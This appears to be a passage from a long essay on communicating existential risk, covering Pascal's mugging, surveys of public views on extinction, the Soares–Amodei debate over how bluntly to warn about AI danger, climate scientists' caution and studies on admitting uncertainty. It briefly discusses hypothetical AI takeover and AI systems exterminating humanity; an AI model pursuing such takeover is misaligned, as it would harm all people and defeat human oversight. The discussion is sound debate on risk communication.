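A writer for Homeland Security Newswire complains that people will accept almost any sacrifice if it is weighed against human extinction. This is a serious objection to the calculation that counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley, who have some sympathy for that calculation, say a government that took it literally might cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for more protection, hold back technologies that carry only a minuscule risk, and fund sealed colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation.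 They say the argument "overshoots" and that no democratic government could sustain such a policy.

Bostrom's argument is even more extreme. He estimates that there might be 10⁵² future lives of ordinary length if minds could run on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. But he says only that "one might consequently argue" for this conclusion, and he treats maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends. He also says that saving a billion people would itself change the amount of existential risk, and that this effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. So by his reasoning, a government that let a billion people die for the sake of the future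 might well make that future worse.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view behind such conclusions, which is that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a minuscule chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its best-known form, Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to create a vast number of happy lives. You think there is almost no chance that he is telling the truth. He keeps making the promise bigger until the probability multiplied by the promised value exceeds the value of your wallet. He can always reach that point because there is no limit to what he can promise.

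The flaw in the victim's reasoning is surprisingly hard to identify. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving a billion instead. Most people would probably accept. Now suppose the offers continue, each with a vastly larger benefit but only 99.9% of the previous chance of success. After 20,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid this, you have to refuse a trade that looks just as attractive as the ones you accepted before it.

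One way out is to set a floor and treat any probability below, say, one in a million as zero. This excludes the mugger and Bostrom's one in 100 million, but keeps Gowers's 0.1 points, which is one in a thousand. A floor makes sense only for the whole danger and the whole effort, because dividing either into small enough parts puts every part below the floor. A one in 100,000 danger could consist of a hundred separate dangers of one in 10 million each, all of which the rule would ignore. If 10,000 researchers together cut the risk by 0.1 points, each contributes one in 10 million on average, and the rule would count every contribution as zero. Even then, a floor is hard to apply because the argument for a tiny probability may be wrong.

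Comparing rival uses of the money does more to control costs. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save, before discounting, and a government can compare that with what it pays to save lives through road safety or pollution rules. If another programme saves lives for $1 million each, the government should fund that first. The comparison also helps against the mugger, because you could give your money to vaccine research instead, which has a far better supported chance of doing enormous good. It does less to restrain someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, because the best project could still justify spending the whole budget.

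The best safeguard is to use the argument only for risks that are well above negligible, and only for precautions with a believable chance of working. A 1% risk of death in ten years is far higher than the odds of meeting someone with magical powers. The objection that the argument justifies almost any cost is false if the calculation counts only living people, since there are at most 8.3 billion of them to save. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries could reasonably share the cost.

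Unlikely outcomes can also account for much of the expected harm from risks that don't involve extinction. In *The Risky Language of Climate Uncertainty*, Wagner cites estimates of how much eight climate tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, would add to the economic cost of climate change. The average addition is at least 25%, but there is a 10% chance that they would more than double the cost. If the average is 25%, that 10% chance contributes at least 10 of the 25 percentage points, so a planner who dismissed it as unlikely would leave out at least two-fifths of the expected extra cost.

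The Homeland Security Newswire writer also points out that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, which holds for every version of the argument. Even Bostrom blurs this distinction once, when he calls the existential risk of the coming centuries "significant" and says that perhaps the strongest reason for this judgement is how much humanity could lose. "Significant" can mean large or worth acting on, and the potential loss supports only the second meaning. His next sentence shows that he meant this, but a reader could easily conclude that extinction is more likely because it would be so bad.

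### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Parfit's guess about what most people think went untested for decades, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it on about 2,100 people in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. (The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.) Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% or that between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

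Participants each read one of five versions, assigned at random. The basic version described only the three outcomes. The second replaced people with zebras and the third replaced death with sterility, because the researchers expected both changes to draw attention away from the victims' suffering. The fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and said that humanity could have a long future even after losing most of its members but none if it went extinct. The fifth described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. Smaller studies used the basic and ideal-future versions with Oxford students and with 71 people, mostly effective altruists, who considered existential risk the most important cause.

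| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Ideal future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show how many of the people who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. Every change to the basic version made a statistically significant difference, except the sterility version in the American sample and the ideal future version among people devoted to reducing existential risk.

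Parfit was right that most people would see a greater difference between no catastrophe and the first catastrophe than between the first and the second, but they did not make a mistake. The first catastrophe kills about 6.6 billion of 8.3 billion people, and the second kills 1.7 billion more. Someone who cares only about the victims should say that the first difference is greater.

The long-term reminder is the most useful to a speaker because it roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, without any claim about how likely extinction is. However, it directed participants' attention, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Describing an ideal future had a larger effect, but an honest speaker can't do that, since nobody can promise that survivors will abolish war and sadness. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with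 Parfit more often if they thought about the question longer. They note that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this is only a correlation.

### Where the public ranks it

People can think that extinction would be terrible and still want the government to deal with other things first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

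People can consider extinction possible and still think it too unlikely to deserve top priority. The median American put the chance at 5% this century, and the median of 143 Chinese participants was 15%. Asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the Americans gave a median of 30% and the Chinese 40%. Other surveys have found much lower estimates. According to 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, over 30% of the Americans whom Spencer Greenberg surveyed put the chance of extinction within 50 years below one in 10 million. At that probability, the expected toll is under 830 deaths. Describing the stakes won't settle these people's disagreement with the speaker, which is about how likely extinction is.

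A danger to everyone should probably not need a 30% chance of happening to become the top priority. People who set the bar that high may do so partly because of scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Coleman and colleagues tested a remedy on 1,000 Americans. Before asking about extinction, they asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. This effect is clear but small compared with the difference in scale. Someone who set the threshold for the city at 10% and adjusted it strictly for the number of people would set the threshold for eight billion at about 0.001%.

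Even experts lose their feel for numbers this large. Bostrom says that his tiny reduction in risk, applied to 10⁵² lives with a 1% chance, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which makes 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰,

which is ten billion times more. The mistake makes no difference to his argument, and a reader could easily go past it without sensing that anything was wrong.

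Vivid description has the opposite weakness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "probability neglect" to describe how strong emotion can make people think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. A speaker who describes the last days of humanity may frighten an audience as much about a one-in-a-million danger as about a one-in-ten danger. The audience may then see little point in a programme that lowers the risk from 3% to 2.9%, because the frightening picture stays the same. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points accounts for Gowers's eight million lives, and people can only care about them if they pay attention to the probability.

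Teaching people the arithmetic doesn't seem to solve this. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some of 568 Americans to multiply likelihood by magnitude, with practice questions about dangers such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most understood it, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did. The trained group's median estimate of its likelihood was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%. The city question had changed the threshold, but it didn't change priorities either.

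Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that many people would rather relieve present suffering than protect the distant future, though the experiments did not examine this second explanation closely. If it is right, that is a reason to begin with the benefits to people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley do. Their comparison with car accidents gives people a good sense of how large a 1% risk is, but even that may not help much, because reducing car crashes came last when Coleman and colleagues asked people to rank the eight issues.

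## Deciding how much of one's own alarm to voice

In surveys, people who work on existential risk have given much higher estimates of the risk than the American public has, so a speaker from that field will often be far more alarmed than the audience expects. The speaker can say so, raise a milder worry that the audience seems more likely to listen to, or wait to be asked.

People who agree about a danger can disagree sharply about how much of their alarm to voice. People worried about AI have argued about this most openly in the past two years. Climate scientists have argued about it for longer, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check.

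### The case for plain statement

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) urges people to say what they actually believe about the danger, even if they work in AI policy. Soares is the institute's president, and when he wrote the post, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks listeners pick up the speaker's attitude. They treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and they are more likely to take the risk seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

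He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares offers a test of whether a speaker has been plain enough: "have you communicated the real core of the situation and its direness" as you see it? He says this is different from causing as much concern as you can. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence fails the test if they talk only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. So does someone who thinks disaster is quite likely but argues that even a very small chance deserves attention. That argument is honest if the speaker believes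 the risk is 0.4%, but misleading if they believe it is 25%.

People with moderate beliefs can pass the test too. One commenter, who doesn't accept the claim in the book's title, said a person could state with the same conviction that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. But a speaker who sincerely and wrongly expects extinction by 2030 would also pass, so listeners still need to know the speaker's probability and reasons.

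Soares cites the advance praise for the book as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He admits that famous people seldom replied to unexpected emails, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that some serious people will put their names to a very blunt warning, but without a milder book for comparison, we can't tell whether one would have done worse.

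Soares's other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, while Soares blamed the mildness, because politicians thought the bill was about an ordinary industry and argued about competition with China. He concedes that the episode fits both explanations.

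When a commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, Soares partly agreed. As far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So he and the drafter also judged the bill by different standards. A drafter who wants a law this year and an advocate who wants voters to understand the danger could agree on every fact and still choose different words.

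### The case for restraint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for restraint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He writes that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although in his view the real danger had come considerably closer.

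He also asks people to acknowledge uncertainty, and to press for limited rules while researchers find out whether there is evidence for stronger ones. But he doesn't want anyone to keep quiet. He calls the essay an attempt to "jolt people awake", and describes several ways AI systems might exterminate humanity. He denies that this is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. A measured warning accurately expresses those beliefs, but someone who shares Soares's expectations couldn't honestly give the same warning.

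Amodei takes the admission of uncertainty too far in one place. He says that nothing in the essay is intended to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". A few paragraphs later, he gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years. He then calls misalignment a real risk "with a measurable probability" but doesn't give the probability, so readers have to guess how likely he thinks a disaster is.

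Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, liked much of the essay but objected to how it treats people more worried than its author. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls "doomerism" a slur and says the label "quasi-religious" lowers the status of people who speak plainly but doesn't answer their arguments. He blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and on people who think the warnings were overblown because nobody has died yet. He admits that the worried side made mistakes, including the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. But he thinks most of its members have been extraordinarily restrained, and that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying."

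His example is Amodei writing "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". The criticism is fair. The essay discusses extermination, but a busy official who reads only its list of five risks will not find the word there. "AI takeover" would have been the better heading, since "everyone dies" describes only one way a takeover might end.

It is harder to say who is right about the backlash. Amodei doesn't name the voices he has in mind or show that they changed any politician's mind, and Mowshowitz doesn't explain how he separates the effect of lobbying from fatigue. Leaving the voices unnamed also lets readers apply "doomerism" to anyone who sounds more worried than they are. The label could then hurt the many people who, as Amodei himself says, have thought about these risks soberly for years.

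Mowshowitz is more alarmed than Amodei overall, but he thinks powerful AI is less likely to arrive soon. Amodei says it could be one or two years away, while Mowshowitz gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz worries that if it doesn't, people will remember Amodei for a failed prediction.

### Holding back without misleading people

Nobody has to begin every conversation with extinction. If a reporter asks an AI researcher about jobs, the researcher can talk about jobs. But suppose a senator asks what worries the researcher most, and the researcher, who privately fears extinction, talks about jobs anyway. Even if every sentence in the answer is true, the senator will leave with a false belief about what the researcher thinks. If the senator later learns the truth, perhaps from a resignation letter like Coxon's, the senator will trust the researcher's other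 statements less.

Supporting a modest measure creates a similar problem. Soares thinks that people can tell when something is "fishy", and that a request for annual reports looks fishy if it comes from someone who expects everybody to die. Amodei fears that sweeping demands provoke a backlash. A speaker can deal with both worries by explaining why the request is so much smaller than the danger:

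> I think there is about a one in four chance that this technology ends humanity or takes away its future. This bill wouldn't prevent that. I support it because it would let us find out which companies are testing for the danger.

A speaker may also be sure of the danger but unsure of the remedy. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggests that people who can't decide whether the risk is 25% or more than 90% end up sounding vague, and forget that they think the race to superintelligence is reckless either way. One commenter replied that he couldn't honestly just say "this should stop", because at 25% some ways of stopping would make matters worse. He compared saying it to Iranian leftists confidently saying that the Shah's regime had to end, when much depended on how it ended.

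Another described colleagues who would like development to stop if that were possible, but who tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. Outsiders mistake this practical doubt for reassurance. The colleagues could say, "I wish nobody were building this, but I haven't yet seen a plan for stopping that I trust."

### Scientists and the side of least drama

Scientists may also understate a danger out of professional habit. For years, sceptics have accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and research money. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues checked the accusation by collecting studies that compared the IPCC's older projections with what had happened since.

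The IPCC's temperature projections had mostly been about right. But its 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, and from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The 1990 report, by contrast, had overestimated sea-level rise. Summer ice in the Arctic was shrinking faster than in any of the models the IPCC had assessed. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama".

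They trace this to values that usually serve science well, such as restraint, dispassion and scepticism. A dramatic claim has to meet a higher standard of evidence, and a scientist who makes one and turns out to be wrong suffers for it. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11 an Arctic hole did form, comparable to some over Antarctica.

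Outside attacks can't fully explain the reluctance, because Brysse and colleagues also see it where no industry had anything to lose. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

The team's interviews come closest to showing a gap between private and published views. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that both underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are the recollections of two people, but they describe scientists collectively publishing something milder than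 they believed.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a risk can be understated without anyone lying. The scientists who wrote it knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than their models predicted. They had no agreed way to predict what the ice would do next, so they left out any future acceleration and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several of the report's writers told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. In 2021 the panel handled the problem better by keeping its main range and adding a separate 2-metre case.

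The critique *Science is the Shortcut* (2013) disputes the evidence for a bias. It counts eleven predictions in the paper, five of them accurate, five too mild and one too dramatic, and points out that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings. It also quotes Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, who said the mistakes found in that report all seemed to make climate change look more serious than it was.

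The critic's own count allows a rough check. Six of the predictions missed, and five of those were too mild. If a miss were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least five out of six being too mild would be

(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

That is weak evidence of a bias. Three of the eleven predictions are successive estimates of the same sea level, and the permafrost case is something the models omitted, not a failed forecast. Brysse and colleagues call least drama a hypothesis and say that their cases are a small part of the whole. The cases are better evidence against habitual exaggeration than for habitual understatement.

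### From understatement to overshooting

The campaigners Spratt and Dunlop (2018) draw a much stronger conclusion in *What Lies Beneath*, a report published by the Melbourne think tank Breakthrough. They argue that the IPCC's caution has become dangerous because the panel needs consensus among scientists and then approval from governments, and both steps can remove the worst possibilities. Much of the report's opening case consists of statements by well-known scientists and economists who think that official assessments, or their own earlier ones, were too mild.

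In the foreword, the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber says the report offers a new perspective rather than new facts. He thinks calculating probabilities makes little sense in the most critical cases, such as the failure of whole states, because nothing comparable has happened before. Instead, he says, researchers should identify developments that are consistent with known processes. This is good advice for choosing a scenario, but people who retell a scenario without a probability can easily turn it into a forecast.

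That happened to Breakthrough's next well-known paper, an eight-page scenario for 2050 published in 2019. Reason's *We're All Gonna Die* quotes a Vice headline that announced a "high likelihood of human civilization coming to an end" in 2050. In Science Feedback's *IFLScience story on speculative report provides little scientific context*, Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, said another outlet's headline overstated the paper's conclusions, because in the scenario the slide towards collapse only begins around 2050 and takes a long time. He also said the paper itself was "already overdoing things" and over-interpreted published work.

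The climate scientist Michael Mann was harsher, calling the paper "overblown rhetoric, exaggeration, and unsupportable doomist framing", according to Science 2.0's *Climate change will not end human civilization by 2050*. *Thirty years to climate meltdown* (2019) reports that he also thought the paper could be counter-productive, though another climate scientist, Mark Maslin, said it underlined the deep concerns of some security experts.

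Mann doesn't always prefer the milder claim. A year earlier, Spratt and Dunlop had supported their own case by quoting his complaint that the IPCC's 2012 report on extreme weather missed a chance to show politicians the extent of the crisis. He could think, without contradiction, that the panel was too cautious about heatwaves and that Breakthrough was too alarming about the end of civilisation. If past assessments underestimated melting ice, that is a reason to raise the estimate for ice, but it is very little evidence about whether governments will collapse.

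In *Don't Walk That Plank*, Bish (2019) defends Breakthrough by comparing a plank over a stream with the same plank over a ravine a thousand feet deep. The chance of falling is the same, but no sane person would treat the two alike. The comparison explains well why magnitude matters. However, it assumes that things would get as bad as Breakthrough's paper said, and Mann's complaint was that the paper had not supported that claim.

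A speaker who thinks an official estimate is too mild can say so while keeping the two judgements separate, as in "The panel projects up to 0.59 metres. I expect more, because that figure doesn't account for the ice speeding up." Listeners can then tell how much of the alarm is the speaker's own.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

When the head of an AI company says that AI could end humanity, some people take it as advertising. A product that might kill everyone must be very powerful, which could impress investors and customers. Strict rules might also protect large companies from small ones that can't afford to comply. In a remark that Soares quotes, J.D. Vance said AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

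A company's warning that its product might kill its customers would be a risky advertisement. It gives governments a reason to regulate the product, the public a reason to demand a pause, and employees a reason to leave. Few companies in other industries try to attract customers this way. But a company can avoid much of this risk by warning about the danger in general while opposing particular remedies. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic argued against SB 1047 by calling for narrow, careful rules, though he considered the bill remarkably narrow. What a company asks lawmakers to do, and what it gives up while waiting for them, are better evidence of its motives than how frightening its essays are.

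AI companies can also profit from sounding calm. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses the industry of painting its critics as "crazy weirdos" and of demanding definitive proof of disaster before it will change course. So people accuse the same companies of both playing up and playing down the danger for money. The companies could be doing both with different audiences, but if the profit motive can explain any statement, it is little help in judging a particular one. The companies' critics have interests too. Soares, for example, ends his appeal for courage by asking readers to pre-order his book.

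A speaker's motive is also weak evidence of whether a warning is correct. Sceptics made a similar accusation against climate scientists, and Brysse and colleagues could answer it by comparing forecasts with measurements. There are no measurements of human extinction, so a listener who distrusts the speaker has to examine the steps of the argument.

Speakers should still disclose their interests, for the reason Schneider gave when he asked scientists to admit their values. It is better for an audience to learn of a conflict from the speaker than from a critic, and people who know about it can look for a second opinion from someone without the same stake. But they can't tell from the disclosure how far to adjust the speaker's estimate. An employee with shares in an AI company might try to protect their value by playing down the danger or by exaggerating the technology's power, so listeners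 who know about the shares can't tell whether to raise the employee's estimate or lower it. Disclosure also doesn't help if the employee's evidence is confidential. In that case, the employer's permission for an outsider to check the evidence would help listeners more than knowing about the shares.

### When to leave out the details

A speaker can be completely open about how bad and how likely a disaster is and still refuse to explain how to cause one. Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for risks that come from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The obvious example is detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. A general idea can also be dangerous without any data if people learn from it that something is possible. Even public information can become more dangerous when a credible person draws attention to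 it, because someone who wants to do harm no longer has to work out which published facts matter.

Warnings have drawn attention to dangerous weapons before. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy such weapons were to make.

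The risk that speaking candidly will help someone cause a disaster varies a great deal from one danger to another. Climate scientists rarely have to withhold anything for this reason, because reading that the sea might rise by 2 metres doesn't enable anyone to melt an ice sheet. Saying that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction doesn't help anyone bring it about either. In biology, though, the step that makes a scenario convincing may be the one that a malicious reader lacks.

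Most audiences don't need the technical details of a threat. A legislator deciding whether to pay for better disease surveillance needs to know that an engineered pathogen could spread faster than manufacturers could make a vaccine, how likely experts think this is, and what the surveillance would change. Naming the pathogen, the method or the gap in existing safeguards adds little to the decision. To convey urgency, speakers often say such weapons are cheap and easy to make. This is probably the worst habit, because it encourages people who might want to make them and doesn't help the legislator decide what to fund.

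Leaving out a step makes the warning harder to check. A speaker can make up for some of this by showing the full argument in confidence to specialists who have no stake in the answer, then telling the public who they were and whether they agreed. Speaking early also helps, because there is less to hide when the method doesn't exist yet. The scientists who warned about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) did so before anyone could make it.

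Secrecy is convenient for people with weak arguments, so safety should count as a reason to withhold a detail only when the detail would help someone cause the disaster. It is not a reason to withhold details that would only frighten people, embarrass a laboratory or lower a company's share price.

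## What admitting doubt does to trust and concern

People who speak openly about a danger may still hide their doubts about it, because they expect an audience to stop listening if they say "we don't know". Researchers have tested whether this happens in dozens of experiments, mostly on subjects far less serious than human extinction. Admitting doubt usually lowers trust in the speaker only slightly or not at all. The main exception is admitting that experts disagree, which anyone who describes existential risks honestly has to do.

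Hiding doubt has drawbacks too. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which it used to argue for war. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) recount in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that an official inquiry later found no deliberate distortion, but that the dossier had left out or obscured doubts in the original, non-public assessments. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. The confident version probably persuaded more people in 2002, and a researcher who surveyed its readers the week it came out might have concluded that leaving out the doubts had worked.

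### Ranges and vague statements

The same Cambridge group later recruited 5,780 people for four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read the estimate and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report it came from.

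| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with the range could be due to chance. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The topic made no meaningful difference.

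The second experiment, with 877 people, varied the amount of doubt. Some ranges were half as wide as before and some twice as wide, and the vague sentence now used "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The vague wording again reduced trust in the number more than the ranges did, but this time it didn't reduce trust in the writers. People who saw a wide range did not think the number was more uncertain than people who saw a narrow one. They may not have known what counts as wide for unemployment figures. A listener who hears that a risk is "between 0.1% and 10%" might likewise miss that the top is a hundred times the bottom.

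In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news story about unemployment falling by 116,000, which expressed doubt about the figure in one of seven ways or not at all. Giving the estimate followed by the range (17,000 to 215,000) did not measurably reduce trust in the number. Giving only the range, writing "±99,000" or adding the vague sentence each lowered trust by about half a point. The word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers who saw it thought the number was just as certain as before, so it doesn't work as an admission of doubt. None of the seven versions reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures, compared with the story that mentioned no doubt.

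The fourth experiment used figures on migration from the European Union, because unemployment figures don't make many people angry. Its 1,050 participants were representative of Britain by age, gender and region. Only the vague sentence lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28, and nothing lowered trust in the civil servants. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but they reacted to the doubt the same way as everyone else.

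When van der Bles and her colleagues pooled these four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the vague sentence would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader of the estimate alone about 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the range and 50% if doubt had no effect. The range barely changed trust in the source (0.03), and the vague sentence lowered it slightly (0.21).

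The BBC test ran on 15 October 2019 in a real article about the labour market. Each reader was randomly shown one of three versions of the article, which said unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers gave usable answers to a short survey. Those who saw the range found the figure a little less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. This is encouraging, although those who chose to answer were mostly men and already thought highly of the statisticians. The test also left out the vague sentence that had reduced trust online.

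It is reasonable for people who assumed a figure was exact to trust it a bit less after seeing a range. Speakers have more reason to worry about whether people trust them, and the ranges had almost no effect on that. But admitting doubt never significantly raised trust in these experiments either, so nobody should recommend it as a way to win people over.

Later work mostly agrees. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study that showed Covid-19 statistics to more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Ranges slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source, while vague statements lowered trust in both. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies by Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies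 found no effect.

### When experts disagree

An estimate with a range still comes from one source. The audience may react differently if it learns that the experts contradict one another. To compare such cases, Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments from 48 publications, with almost 39,000 participants, and sorted the doubts into four kinds:

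- **Deficient uncertainty** is a known gap in knowledge, as in "much remains unknown and more research is still needed".
- **Technical uncertainty** is doubt expressed in numbers, such as a range or a probability.
- **Scientific uncertainty** is the possibility that future research will overturn what scientists now believe.
- **Consensus uncertainty** is disagreement among experts or conflict between pieces of evidence.

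Gustafson and Rice found that consensus uncertainty, or disagreement among experts, did the most harm, with negative effects in 17 publications. They found no harm from technical uncertainty and mixed results for known gaps, while few researchers had tested scientific uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice suggest that people dislike conflict more than ambiguity, and that only disagreement, of the four types, implies that some experts think the claim is wrong.

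The pattern is slightly less consistent than they say. One early study in their collection, on chemical hazards, found that giving a range raised trust in the scientists but lowered opinions of their expertise. In another, on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge.

Some of the results counted as "harm" are also ones that an honest speaker should welcome. In seven of the 17 publications, the only negative effect Gustafson and Rice list is that people thought the experts were less certain or felt less certain themselves. If the experts do disagree, those people have understood the message. The other ten are more worrying, because participants became less convinced, less trusting, less aware of a risk or less willing to act.

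These losses are small on average. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covers 43 articles and estimates the effect of consensus uncertainty at −0.12 standard deviations. Doubt that came from limited knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations.

The effect of admitting doubt also depends on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of doubt on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some harm on climate change but none on the hazards of operating machinery. Gustafson and Goldberg (2024), in *How to Communicate Uncertainty Without Losing Credibility*, describe another experiment in which disagreement lowered scientists' credibility on toxic sludge but not on the return of wolves. They infer that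 people demand certainty about dangers that are serious, immediate or personal. They advise that speakers can feel confident admitting doubt when the experts agree and the audience has little at stake.

Existential risk meets neither condition. The stakes are as high as they can be, and the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave very different estimates. It may help that few people feel personally threatened by extinction the way they would by toxic sludge near their homes, but none of these experiments tested that.

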